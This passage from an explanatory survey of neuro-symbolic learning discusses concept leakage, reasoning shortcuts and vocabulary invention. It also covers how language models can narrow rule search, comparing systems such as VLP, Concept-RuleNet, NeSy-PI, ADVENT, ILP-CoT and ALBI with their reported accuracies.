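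Leakage is hard to measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier used to calculate it, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data. Low leakage also doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a variant called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information and don't explain the predictions.

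The simplest protection against leakage is to pass on only yes or no for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls models that do this "hard" concept bottleneck models, and a logical rule over rounded symbols has the same protection. Rounding removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.91. Training can still push near_door below 0.5 at every shaded spot, but someone checking the concept would see that as an error. Rounding can also reduce accuracy, which is the main argument for tolerating leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the label depends on something the list leaves out.

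### Should a general model supply the concepts?

Shortcuts arise because the network learns its concepts from the final labels. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue for avoiding this kind of training. They would prompt a foundation model, meaning a large model that has already learned from general data, to name the symbols, and pass its answers to a program. They compared this approach with two systems, Scallop and ISED, that train a perception network through the program. The table shows the best accuracy of each kind:

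| Task | Trained through the program | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Evaluate handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Infer family relationships from text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Answer questions about a scene | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Identify a plant from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

They group their objections to training under three "pitfalls". The compute pitfall is that training a specialized network brings less benefit as general models improve. Accuracy rose from 25% to 90% on scenes and from 21.5% to 39% on leaves between the smallest and largest versions of the model Qwen2.5-VL.

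The data pitfall is that a specially trained network learns the quirks of its dataset. Adding 3% random noise to the images cut the trained system's accuracy by 21 percentage points on arithmetic and 11 on leaves, compared with 6 points on each for the prompted system. Stein and colleagues also show a digit that looks like a 1 but that the dataset labels as a 2. Gemini classified it as a 1 and Scallop as a 2. The researchers suspect that Scallop's network had memorised the image, but it could also have learned how people in this dataset write a 2, so the noise test is better evidence.

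The program pitfall, also called symbol hallucination, is a broader form of the reasoning shortcut. It includes cases where the program is imperfect, so only wrong symbols lead to the right answer. In one family story, Gemini extracted the correct relationships, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop's network output a made-up fact, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then answered correctly.

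The leaf task is their main example. A decision tree from a plant database uses a leaf's margin, shape and texture to identify its species. For one leaf, Gemini classified the margin as smooth and the texture as glossy, while Scallop's network classified the margin as finely toothed and the texture as smooth. Scallop identified the right species, but neither property is clear from the photograph.

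Since the dataset has no labels for these properties, Stein and colleagues asked people. They took leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and Gemini had not, and chose 15 for each property on which the two disagreed. Ten people, hired online, then judged whether Scallop's network was right:

| Property | Agreement between people (kappa) | Answers that called Scallop's network wrong |
|---|---|---|
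| Shape | 0.34 | 60% |
| Margin | 0.32 | 59% |
| Texture | 0.05 | 47% |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The texture answers are therefore close to noise, and the other two show only a modest majority against Scallop. The participants were not botanists, and they spent about eight seconds on each question. The test also left out every leaf that Gemini identified correctly, so it doesn't measure how often Scallop's concepts are wrong overall. It supports the narrower conclusion that much of Scallop's advantage on these leaves did not come from detecting properties that people could also see.

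Prompting does remove one cause of the problem. A model never trained on the final labels won't learn to report a red light when the image shows a pedestrian just because both mean "stop". Marconato and colleagues add that a general model has to tell different colours and shapes apart to match huge numbers of images to their captions, which works like training on many tasks at once.

Still, the concepts can be wrong for other reasons. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from vision-language models (VLMs) with labels from people. On photographs of birds, 97% of the features the best VLM reported were present, and it found 90% of all the features present. On simple computer-generated shapes, no VLM got more than 32% of its reports right, perhaps because such images were unlike its training data.

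They also trained concept bottleneck models on VLM labels and then fitted a linear layer to predict the final labels. On the computer-generated shapes, one of these models scored 0.96 for its final labels but only 0.31 for its concepts, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on human concept labels scored 0.99 on both. The linear layer could predict the final labels from useful information in badly named concepts. A rule learner could do the same with a VLM's symbols, since it is also fitted to the final labels. Using a VLM for perception therefore prevents rule learning from changing the concepts, but the rule can still inherit the concepts' mistakes.

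Better models should make fewer of these mistakes. The strongest models Stein and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Debole and colleagues used smaller ones, so neither group's accuracy figures describe the models of late 2026. But no model can reliably read a leaf's texture from a photograph that doesn't show it. A general model may also apply "near" as most people would, even when the passenger means something different. And fine-tuning the model on the passenger's final labels would bring shortcuts back. Stein and colleagues accept that risk in specialised fields, where prompting may fail and fine-tuning needs less data than training from scratch.

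### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts by hand. A few images labeled "pedestrian, no red light" would reveal a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. But in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations. Fewer labels are needed if the network reads each object separately, because what it learns about a door in one scene then carries over to others. This requires a way to separate the objects first.

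*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) further reduces the number of labels needed. Its system compares each image with a few labelled examples, or prototypes, of each concept. If images of the same concept form well-separated groups, one labelled example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling. The system learned better concepts on both synthetic tasks and driving photographs. But according to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels have removed every shortcut in the driving task.

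Editing the rules can take less work. Adding the constraint that a red and a green light cannot both be on helps to distinguish red lights from pedestrians, who can appear alongside a green light. An expert must find a true constraint that the shortcut violates. In the addition task, any new constraint would change the task itself.

Another option is to train one network on several tasks that share concepts, so that a reading has to fit all the labels at once. In the two training examples above, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, labelling the product as well as the sum still leaves a wrong reading, although Marconato and colleagues say it excludes them all. Swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sum nor the product. A third label, for whether the first digit is larger, would exclude the swap. In the taxi example, each new passenger is in effect another task. A passenger who wants a door and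 one who wants shade provide different training signals for telling the two apart, but labels have to be collected from both.

A reconstruction loss needs no extra labels. A second network redraws the image from the concepts, and training penalises the difference from the original. If the first network labels both 2 and 8 as "even", the second lacks the information to redraw the right digit. The loss therefore discourages merging concepts, but not renaming or swapping them. It also adds a network to train, and redrawing a street scene is far harder than redrawing a digit. Contrastive learning takes less compute. It trains the network to give the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images.

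Bortolotti and colleagues tried these methods on systems that also learn the rule. Contrastive learning reduced merging, but neither contrastive learning nor reconstruction made the concepts or the rule more accurate. Concept labels made both more accurate.

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts to distrust. The bears method trains several perception networks, usually five to ten, to get the labels right while differing as much as possible in the concepts they predict. In the driving task, one network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, but all of them have to recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain scores for pedestrians and red lights and a confident score for green lights.

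A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because most systems treat concepts as independent. Suppose the label implies that exactly one of A and B is true, and the network cannot determine which. It should assign a probability of 0.5 to "only A" and 0.5 to "only B". But if it gives A and B separate probabilities of 0.5, it also assigns 0.25 to both being true and 0.25 to neither being true, and these two cases are impossible given the label.

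The bears method is mainly useful for choosing which concepts a person should label. Marconato and colleagues describe tests in which labelling the concepts its networks disagreed on most removed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single network's uncertainty. The method does not correct any concept itself, and it multiplies the computation needed for training.

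## Where do the concepts come from when nobody lists them in advance?

Almost every learner described so far started with a vocabulary that someone had chosen, so it could not learn a rule about awnings unless someone had listed awnings. Listing every concept that might matter is slow, and a long list makes a learner more likely to find rules that fit the examples only by chance. A language model can write such a list in seconds, though *Self Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision Language Critics* (2025) warns that the concepts it produces can be inaccurate.

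Programs can extend a vocabulary in two ways. A vision-language model (VLM) can name things it finds in the images, which might give the learner a predicate for awnings. The learner can also define a new predicate from ones it already has. It could combine "overhead cover" and "made of cloth" into a predicate that behaves like "awning", but only if the perception network already detects covers and cloth.

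### Letting a model name what is in the pictures

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, describe a system called VLP that builds a new vocabulary for each task and needs no training. In one of their examples, the positive images all show a birthday cake with candles. A VLM that had to state the rule directly answered that all positive images contain a candle or candles, but so did one of the negative images. VLP uses the VLM only to describe the images, and an ordinary search program finds the rule:

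1. The VLM looks at all the task's images together and lists objects, properties and actions, especially ones that appear in some images but not others. For the birthday task, the list includes "birthday cake", "candles", "colorful" and "blow".
2. The VLM describes each image separately, using only the words on the list. One description is `[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`.
3. VLP adds the words to a grammar that defines which programs are possible.
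4. The search program tests candidates on the descriptions and returns the best one.

The grammar contains rules like these:

`bool → and(bool, bool)`
`bool → exists_object(S, object)`
`S → get_objects(IMG)`
`object → birthday cake`

Each rule shows what can replace a type. The type `bool` is a true-or-false value, `IMG` is an image and `S` is the VLM's description of it. The search starts with `bool` and keeps replacing types until none are left. Because the types have to match, the search never tries a program that looks for an object called "colorful".

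VLP also gives each word e a weight, which Wüst and colleagues define as:

w(e) = (n_pos / N_pos) × n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg)

Here n_pos and n_neg count how often the word occurs in positive and negative examples, and N_pos is the number of positive examples. The first factor is high if the word is common among the positive images, and the second if it is rare among the negative ones. A word that never occurs in a positive image gets a weight of 0.01. With invented counts for six positive and six negative images, the weights could be:

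| Word | Positive images | Negative images | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| birthday cake | 6 | 1 | 6/6 × 6/7 = 0.86 |
| candles | 6 | 3 | 6/6 × 6/9 = 0.67 |
| colorful | 6 | 5 | 6/6 × 6/11 = 0.55 |
| person | 1 | 1 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.08 |

The program "there are candles" classifies nine of the 12 images correctly, and "there is a birthday cake" classifies 11. If no negative image has both, this program gets all 12 right:

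`and(exists_object(get_objects(IMG), birthday cake), exists_object(get_objects(IMG), candles))`

Suppose the only negative image with a cake has nothing colourful in it. Then "a birthday cake and something colourful" also classifies all 12 images correctly. VLP breaks such ties by multiplying the weights of everything in the program. The two programs differ only in their last condition, so VLP compares 0.86 × 0.67 = 0.57 for candles with 0.86 × 0.55 = 0.47 for something colourful, and returns the program with candles. To classify a new photograph, the VLM describes it with the same vocabulary and the program checks the description.

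Accuracy always takes priority over these weights. Unlike ILASP and FastLAS, which can ignore an odd example, VLP ranks a program higher if it classifies even one more training image correctly, however long the program is. Only the limits on search time and program size prevent it from fitting every accidental pattern in the data. The standard search lasts ten seconds, and Wüst and colleagues found that longer searches tended to overfit.

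### What VLP gained and where it lost

Wüst and colleagues tested VLP on three sets of Bongard tasks, puzzles about finding the rule that separates two groups of pictures. Each task had 12 labelled photographs. They also tested it on CLEVR-Hans3 and COCOLogic, with 20 labelled images per task. COCOLogic has everyday photographs and rules such as "a dog or a car, but not both". The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive and negative images, so guessing scores 50%. In the middle column, the VLM had to find a rule from the same symbolic descriptions that VLP uses.

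| Model | VLM finds the rule from images | VLM finds the rule from descriptions | VLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4% | 56.6% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1% | 56.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4% | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The descriptions alone didn't help, so the gain came from the search. The weighting formula mattered much less, since giving every word the same weight changed each model's average by about one percentage point at most and improved it for one model.

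The largest gains, between 16 and 40 points, were on CLEVR-Hans3, where the VLMs alone did no better than guessing. VLP scored only 49% to 58% on photographs that illustrate abstract ideas. The VLMs were also least likely to propose the relevant words for these photographs.

On a third set of puzzles, Bongard-OpenWorld, VLP lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 66.2% to 62.9% and Qwen3-VL's from 68.5% to 66.3%. Wüst and colleagues attribute the drops to wrong labels. In a task about tomato dishes, for example, one of the negative images shows a tomato dish. They argue that a VLM tends to give a loose rule that tolerates such mistakes, while VLP finds a precise program that fits them. Their explanation is plausible given how VLP ranks programs, but they illustrate the problem with four of the 200 tasks and don't measure how much of the loss comes from mislabeling.

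Two models also did worse on COCOLogic. Kimi-VL fell from 77.9% to 70.1%, probably in part because about 13% of its descriptions were malformed lists. InternVL3-14B fell from 78.4% to 76.7%, though this drop may be due to chance. When the model always chose its most probable next word instead of sampling, VLP raised its score from 70.5% to 81.1%.

Another test compared VLP with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On COCOLogic, VLP scored 81.8% using a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 78.5%. VLP used 17,404 tokens (word fragments), compared with 115,813 for extended reasoning. These were single runs on at most 200 test images, so the token saving is better established than the difference in accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans3, VLP led by 68.3% to 65.0%, a difference of two images out of 60. With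 Qwen3-VL, extended reasoning scored higher on COCOLogic, by 81.8% to 78.8%. All of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones may need less help from a search.

More labelled images helped VLP but not the VLMs alone. One task's concept was "carrying a surfboard". With 20 images, VLP's program for InternVL3-14B only required someone to be holding something. With 100, the program was more specific and required someone to be holding a surfboard or standing with one. But standing with a surfboard isn't carrying it, and the task's negative images include people who stand near surfboards.

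### Editing the vocabulary

Since the vocabulary is a readable list, a person can change it without retraining a network. Wüst and colleagues tried this on CLEVR-Hans3, where every class depends on the size of objects. InternVL3-8B had put "small" and "large" on its list but often left them out when it described an image. The researchers added functions that question the VLM about size directly, such as whether the image contains a cube that is large compared with the other objects. Accuracy rose to 96%. (They report this figure for InternVL3-14B, but both versions had scored about 74% before the change.)

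They also removed words from the vocabulary. Some of the programs for Qwen3-VL depended on "red" and "gold", which appear in none of the class definitions. One program accepted a scene if it contained both a red object and a gold metal cylinder, or neither. This rule fitted 19 of the 20 labelled images. Deleting "red" and "gold" improved performance by 13.3%.

The edit was safe because the researchers knew the correct rules, but a passenger's preference has no known rule to check against. "Red" might look like a coincidence in 20 street photographs when the passenger actually avoids red-painted kerbs, and deleting the word would then make the right rule impossible to express. Deleting a word also doesn't always remove the information, since "yellow" and "shiny" together could replace "gold".

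The experiment also doesn't show that people can remove the planted confounds in CLEVR-Hans3, such as the grey cubes. Red and gold appear to be accidents of a small sample. Wüst and colleagues took their test images from a part of the dataset that still has those confounds, so a program that relied on grey cubes could have scored well.

A model can propose the edits too. VLP's original functions could not express spatial relations, so it failed on two classic Bongard puzzles with the answer "a triangle above a circle". The researchers showed GPT-5 the existing functions and ten images from one of the puzzles, and asked it for five more. Its proposals included "above", "below" and "left of", and VLP solved both puzzles with these new functions. Two puzzles are very little evidence, especially since GPT-5 may have seen their published solutions during training.

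### Showing a language model what the images contain

VLP tests each candidate rule on labelled images. In Concept-RuleNet, a language model judges the rules instead. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, developed it to fix a fault in an earlier system, Symbol-LLM, which gives a language model only the name of a class. For the basophil, a type of white blood cell, Symbol-LLM produced symbols such as "presence of allergic response". Basophils do take part in allergic reactions, but nobody can see an allergy in a picture of a single cell. Concept-RuleNet therefore begins with the images:

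1. A VLM looks at a sample of training images from each class and lists visual concepts that it sees.
2. A language model reads these concepts and proposes symbols for the class. It then builds rules by completing sentences of the form "if this symbol and [condition], then this class".
3. The same language model rates how likely the class is when the rule's conditions hold. The system keeps rules that score above 0.7, with at most three symbols each.
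4. For a new image, a VLM estimates the probability that each symbol is present. A rule scores as low as its least probable symbol, and each class takes the score of its best rule.

The system then combines the rules with the VLM's own guess about the class:

final score = (1 − λ) × the VLM's direct score + λ × the best rule's score

For one cell, the VLM gave "basophil" a probability of 0.48 and "eosinophil", another type of white blood cell, 0.52. The best basophil rule scored 0.95. With λ at 0.5, the final score for "basophil" was 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.715, and the system changed its answer to "basophil".

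To see where the visual concepts helped, Sinha and colleagues added them to one step at a time. The test used satellite photographs of different kinds of land use, on which the VLM alone scored 41.3%:

| Steps that used the visual concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, as in Symbol-LLM | 48.0% |
| Proposing the first symbols | 49.5% |
| Proposing the first symbols and adding conditions | 55.1% |
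| Both of these and rating the rules | 57.3% |

Most of the gain came when the language model could use the concepts to choose further conditions. Adding images did not always help, since accuracy was 57.3% with 50 images and 56.3% with 90. The value of λ mattered more. Accuracy was 49.3% at 0.3, 57.3% at 0.7 and 48.0% at 0.9, so the rules worked best as a correction to the VLM's guess. The rules therefore only partly explain the final answer, because part of the score comes from the VLM, whose reasoning nobody can read.

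Across five datasets, Concept-RuleNet scored about five points higher than Symbol-LLM when both used the same VLM. Some scores were still very low. On blood cells, Concept-RuleNet raised accuracy from 13.6% to 18.1%, while random guessing among the eight cell types would give 12.5%.

### Defining new predicates from old ones

ILASP used predicate invention in the card game to create "outranked". Predicate invention can make rules shorter or let the learner find rules it would otherwise miss.

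Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, present NeSy-PI, which invents predicates for αILP, the weight-based rule learner that appeared earlier. In one task, the positive images show two objects close together on a table. The system can measure distance, but only as one of 20 bands, from rho0 (touching or nearly so) to rho19 (the full width of the table). A rule that names one band misses pairs in the neighbouring bands. NeSy-PI can join several such rules with "or" to make a single predicate:

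`inv_pred253(A, B) :- rho(A, B, rho4).`
`inv_pred253(A, B) :- rho(A, B, rho5).`

Three more lines add rho6, rho7 and rho8. Ten rules can be joined in 2^10 − 1 − 10 = 1,013 ways, so NeSy-PI scores the combinations and keeps only the best. It uses three measures:

P = the average score of the predicate on positive images
N = the average of (1 − score) on negative images
PN = P × N

For "close", the invented predicate raised αILP's PN from 0.43 to 0.91, with P rising from 0.43 to 1.00 and N falling from 1.00 to 0.91. On a task where three objects had to share a colour and shape, PN rose from 0.34 to 0.92. Sha and colleagues left out the hand-written definitions of ideas such as "same colour" that αILP normally receives, so the comparison shows what invention adds when nobody has supplied them.

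NeSy-PI was less useful for recognising letters made from arranged objects, where αILP already did well. Adding it raised the average PN from 0.855 to 0.911 and cut the average training time per letter from 126 minutes to 65. Sha and colleagues then made harder negative examples by removing one object from each correct letter. N fell from 0.98 to 0.77, so the learned definitions often accepted letters with a piece missing. αILP alone did slightly worse, at 0.70.

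ADVENT, a system from July 2026, uses a language model to invent the predicates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine types of poker hand, using symbolic facts about the cards rather than images. They disguised each hand as a train and each card as one of its cars so that the language model could not rely on its knowledge of poker. The symbolic learner was Aleph, which cannot invent predicates.

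A hand contains a pair if two cards have the same rank. Aleph could write "some card C1 has rank R and some card C2 has rank R", but this is true of every hand because C1 and C2 can be the same card. It had no way to require that they differ. The language model supplied a predicate that does, shown here in poker terms:

`has_duplicate_rank(H) :- exist_card(H, C1), exist_card(H, C2), C1 \= C2, rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).`

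The condition `C1 \= C2` means that the cards are different. To propose such definitions, the language model receives five positive and two negative examples, along with any predicates that were useful in earlier tasks. The logic language Prolog then runs the proposed definition and returns either an error message or the results for each example. In one run, the model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that it also held for negative examples, and the model revised it. After at most three rounds, Aleph learns a rule with the extended vocabulary.

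Yu and colleagues ran this with seven language models, five times per hand type:

| Method | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, with cards in no fixed order | 0 of 9 hand types |
| Language model proposes predicates once | 58% |
| Language model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| Prolog tests the proposals | 80% |
| Prolog tests them, but no predicates carry over from earlier tasks | 67% |

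Earlier predicates were most useful for hands that combine simpler hands. When the model could reuse them, success on the straight flush, which is both a straight and a flush, rose from 63% to 94%. Success on the plain flush fell from 100% to 91%, perhaps because the extra predicates were a distraction.

### Does the name fit the definition?

None of these systems was directly tested for whether people can tell what a new predicate does from its name. In VLP, the name is almost the whole definition, since "holding" is true of an image whenever the VLM includes the word in its description. Wüst and colleagues measured how often these descriptions were well-formed lists, and had GPT-4o judge whether the vocabulary contained the words a task needed. Neither check shows whether people in the images were holding anything. A user can at least compare a description with its photograph, and the added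 size functions define "large" as large relative to the other objects in the scene.

Sinha and colleagues used a VLM to check whether symbols appeared in the images, and its average estimate was higher for Concept-RuleNet's symbols than for Symbol-LLM's. But such a test can give high scores to symbols that explain nothing. One rule for lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell, requires a "large, dark-stained nucleus" and "lymphocyte morphology". The second condition means little more than "looks like a lymphocyte", so it would score well on images of lymphocytes while only restating the label. Starting from images did not prevent other mistakes. The visual concepts for this class describe lymphocytes in the dermis, a layer of skin, although each image shows a single blood cell.

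NeSy-PI avoids misleading names by numbering its predicates, which leaves the naming to the reader. Naming inv_pred253 "close" would be misleading, because its definition starts at rho4 and excludes the closest objects, those in the four shortest distance bands. The measures P and N did not reveal this gap, presumably because few or no pairs in the images fell into those bands.

ADVENT's names are much easier to read, but Prolog tests only the definitions. If the language model had called has_duplicate_rank "has_same_suit", every test result would have been the same. The learned rule for one pair shows how a name can be wrong even when the tests succeed:

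`one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).`

This rule also accepts three of a kind and a full house, so "at least one pair" would be a more accurate name. Yu and colleagues counted the rule as correct because the negative examples for each hand type came only from lower-ranked hands, and no hand ranked below one pair contains a duplicate.

A predicate's name can also be accurate in one task but misleading in another. ADVENT's predicate has_consecutive_ranks requires that no rank occurs twice and that the highest rank is exactly four above the lowest. This guarantees consecutive ranks in a five-card hand, but in a four-card hand it would accept 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every hand in the poker data has five cards, so no example could reveal the problem. A language model that reused the predicate in a four-card game would have to detect the problem from the predicate's definition.

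## Can a language model narrow the search for the rule?

Once the vocabulary is ready, the learner still has to search for the rule, and ten yes-or-no predicates already allow 59,049 rule bodies. A language model has read a great deal about what people want from a place to get out of a taxi, so it could direct the search towards doors and sidewalks and away from lamp posts. It can do this in four ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the model is wrong:

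| What the model supplies | In the drop-off task | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter list of predicates | only sidewalk, door, blocked and shade | the right rule may be impossible to express |
| Weights on the predicates | doors get more weight than lamps | the search takes longer |
| The structure of the rule | one rule with three conditions | the learner finds only rules of the wrong shape, or none |
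| Complete rules | "on the sidewalk, near a door, not blocked" | a test rejects the rule, if some example contradicts it |

### Choosing the predicates

If the model keeps four of the ten predicates, 3^4 = 81 bodies remain, and the number of pairs falls from 1.74 billion to 3,240. A program that runs a million tests per second would test all the pairs in about three milliseconds instead of half an hour.

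A shorter list also makes it less likely that an irrelevant predicate fits the labels by chance. With four labelled spots, the probability that at least one does is 61% if the list has seven irrelevant predicates and 12.5% if it has one.

The model may drop a predicate the rule needs. If it drops `blocked`, no search over the other predicates can find the passenger's rule. A model that keeps each needed predicate 95% of the time, independently, keeps all three in 86% of tasks, so the search can't find the rule in about one task in seven. The logical preprocessing by Cropper and colleagues avoids this risk because it removes only rules that it can prove to be useless. It also ignores the labels, so one run could serve every passenger who chooses among the same photographs.

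In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025), language models write the whole language bias. One model, the "Actor", reads a few text descriptions and proposes predicates, the types of their arguments, and limits on a rule's length and variables. A "Critic" checks for missing, redundant or irrelevant predicates, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds. A third model translates every description into facts. The symbolic learner MaxSynth then searches for the rules with the lowest total of length and mistakes.

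They compared this with two methods in which the model proposes the rules itself. In the Shoes task, the question is whether a shoe is suitable for business. Zendo, which takes its name from a guessing game, has rules about several pieces and their relations, such as "a small blue piece touches a red one". In both tasks, 10% of the training labels were wrong. The table gives the range of accuracy across GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, all from 2024 or 2025:

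| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes rules as code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| Model writes rules in plain language | 52–83% | 47–73% |
| Model writes the language bias, MaxSynth finds the rules | 88% | 77–81% |

The first method produced no result with Qwen3-32B. The symbolic search was better on relations, and its accuracy depended much less on the choice of model. On Shoes, it did worse than the code the models wrote themselves. An example in the paper suggests a possible reason. One learned rule accepts any shoe that is formal and expensive, but the rule behind the labels also requires black leather. A learner that weighs a rule's length against its accuracy may leave out conditions that affect only a few training examples.

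The test was also easy for the Actor, because Yang and colleagues generated the descriptions from templates that state every relevant attribute. A model could find the right predicates by reading a few of these descriptions, but a street photograph doesn't come with a list of its relevant features. Yu and colleagues similarly object that the method names only what the descriptions state explicitly.

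### Weighting the options instead of removing them

A model can also rank the predicates and leave all of them available. *HYSYNTH* (2024) does this for program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples. It asks a language model for several solutions and counts how often each building block occurs in them. It then gives each building block R the probability:

p(R) = (count of R + α) / (total count + α × number of building blocks)

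The small positive number α gives some probability to predicates that the model never used. Suppose a model writes ten candidate drop-off rules with 30 conditions between them: 12 about sidewalks, 10 about doors and 8 about shade. With ten predicates and α = 1, `on_sidewalk` gets 13/40 = 0.325 and `near_door` gets 11/40 = 0.275. The model never mentioned obstructions, but `blocked` still gets 1/40 = 0.025. If the right rule needs `blocked`, a search that tries the most probable combinations first will find it late, but will find it if it runs for long enough.

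In one of the paper's examples, a grid puzzle, the weights cut the search from about 450,000 programs to 220,000 and made it four times faster. This reduction is much smaller than the one from dropping six predicates, but the weights don't exclude the correct program from the search.

This approach can use wrong guesses as well as right ones. *Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) builds its weights entirely from failed candidates, on the assumption that the correct program resembles them. In the drop-off example it does, since the failed candidates contain two of the three conditions. If the model had written only about shade and benches, weights built this way would have slowed the search. The method is still under development. *Narcissus* (2026) also uses a language model's proposals to decide which programs to try first, because checking a program takes much less computation than finding one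 that passes.

### Keeping the shape of a wrong rule

ILP-CoT, the system in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, uses a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, to describe images as facts and propose rules. It keeps only the structure of these rules. A program replaces their predicates with placeholders, and the symbolic learner Metagol fills these in from the facts. If the model proposes "dogs are blue", Metagol receives the template "? are ?" and may return "cats are yellow".

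For the drop-off task, the model might propose "good if shaded and near a bench". The template then has two conditions on the same spot, and ten predicates can fill it in only 45 ways, ignoring negation. Metagol could find "on the sidewalk and near a door" among these, but not the passenger's actual rule, which has three conditions. The paper lists this dependence on the right structure as a main limitation.

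The test on CLEVR-Hans used Qwen-7B, a small model from 2023, and the task was to assign each image to one of three classes:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model classifies the images directly | 51.6% |
| Model follows the same steps but writes the final rule | 35.9% |
| ILP-CoT with Popper | 46.7% |
| ILP-CoT with Metagol | 81.9% |
| NEUMANN, with perception trained in advance | 97.4% |

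The model's own rules did little better than guessing, which would score 33%. At least 98% of its proposals for single-rule tasks contained a wrong element, and ILP-CoT corrected only about 15% of these errors. Voting probably explains much of the high final accuracy. For each class, the researchers divided 300 images into 60 groups of five, learned a rule from each group and kept the most common one. Nine correct rules out of 60 could win the vote if the 51 wrong ones mostly differed from each other.

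In another test, GPT-4o had to find the rule that separated "liked" images from "disliked" ones. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and generated images to match, rather than using real people's tastes. With five images of each kind, human raters judged 63% of ILP-CoT's rules completely correct. The model scored 34% when it followed the same steps without Metagol and 14% when it stated a rule directly. Without the disliked images, these last two scores rose to 42% and 38%. The disliked images apparently confused the model, whereas a symbolic learner can use each one to eliminate rules.

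### Letting the model propose whole rules

If a language model writes complete rules, a program only has to test them. If each proposal has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent proposals have a 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89% chance of including at least one right rule. But proposals from one model are seldom independent. If all ten are the same rule in different words, the chance is still 20%.

The benefit of sampling more proposals also depends on how the model's correct answers are spread across tasks. A model that is right 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half also averages 20%, but ten proposals from it include a correct one for only about half of the tasks. More proposals would hardly help, because the model never proposes a correct rule for the rest.

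*Hypothesis Search* (2023) was an early version of this approach. A language model writes hypotheses in ordinary language and turns each one into several programs, which the system runs on the examples. This worked better than asking for an answer directly, but the large number of proposals required a lot of computation. A successor, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, updates them after each observation, and uses them to choose the next experiment.

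In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025), Parab, Lu and colleagues examined where the 2023 method goes wrong. They used 100 tasks in which a hidden rule changes one list of numbers into another, such as "sort the distinct numbers from largest to smallest". In each trial, the model writes 64 hypotheses, condenses them to eight, and writes eight programs for each of those. It can revise a failed program up to three times. One answer can take up to 257 calls to the model.

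The method solved about as many tasks as people did, and more than GPT-4o did by writing a program directly. But the 64 hypotheses included a correct one in only 46.4% of trials, partly because the early trials of each task show few examples or none, so the rule is still uncertain. If all trials were equally hard and all hypotheses independent, a 1% chance of success per hypothesis would produce this result. More likely, the model found some rules easily and repeated the same mistakes on others.

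The summary step then lost 26% of the correct hypotheses. A program could have tested all 64, but the model discarded most of them before any were tested.

The final programs nevertheless predicted the next example correctly in 62% of trials. When neither the 64 hypotheses nor the summary contained the correct rule, the program was still right in 37% of trials. Some of these programs may have reached the correct rule through revision after a failed test. Others may have followed a different rule that happened to agree on the one new example, so the method probably found the correct rule in fewer than 62% of trials.

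### ALBI: a language model inside Popper's loop

ALBI, the system that Benterki and colleagues built, keeps Popper's cycle of proposing, testing and learning from failure, but a language model makes the proposals. Each task runs as follows:

1. The model receives the background knowledge, all the examples and the list of allowed predicates. It proposes three candidates: a simple one, a more specific one and one with a different structure.
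2. Prolog tests each candidate on every example.
3. If none is right, the model receives the best candidate, the number of examples it got wrong, some of those examples, and a label such as "too general". It then proposes three more.
4. This continues for up to 20 rounds.

ALBI's scoring heavily favors candidates that accept no negative example. Such a candidate gets 100 plus the percentage of positive examples it accepts, rounded down. Any other candidate gets its F1 score divided by one plus the number of negative examples it accepts. With eight positive examples, a rule that accepts six of them and no negative ones scores 175, while one that accepts all eight and one negative example scores 0.94 / 2 = 0.47. ALBI would keep the first rule and prompt the model for another to cover the two remaining positive examples, which is useful if a passenger has two separate reasons for liking a spot.

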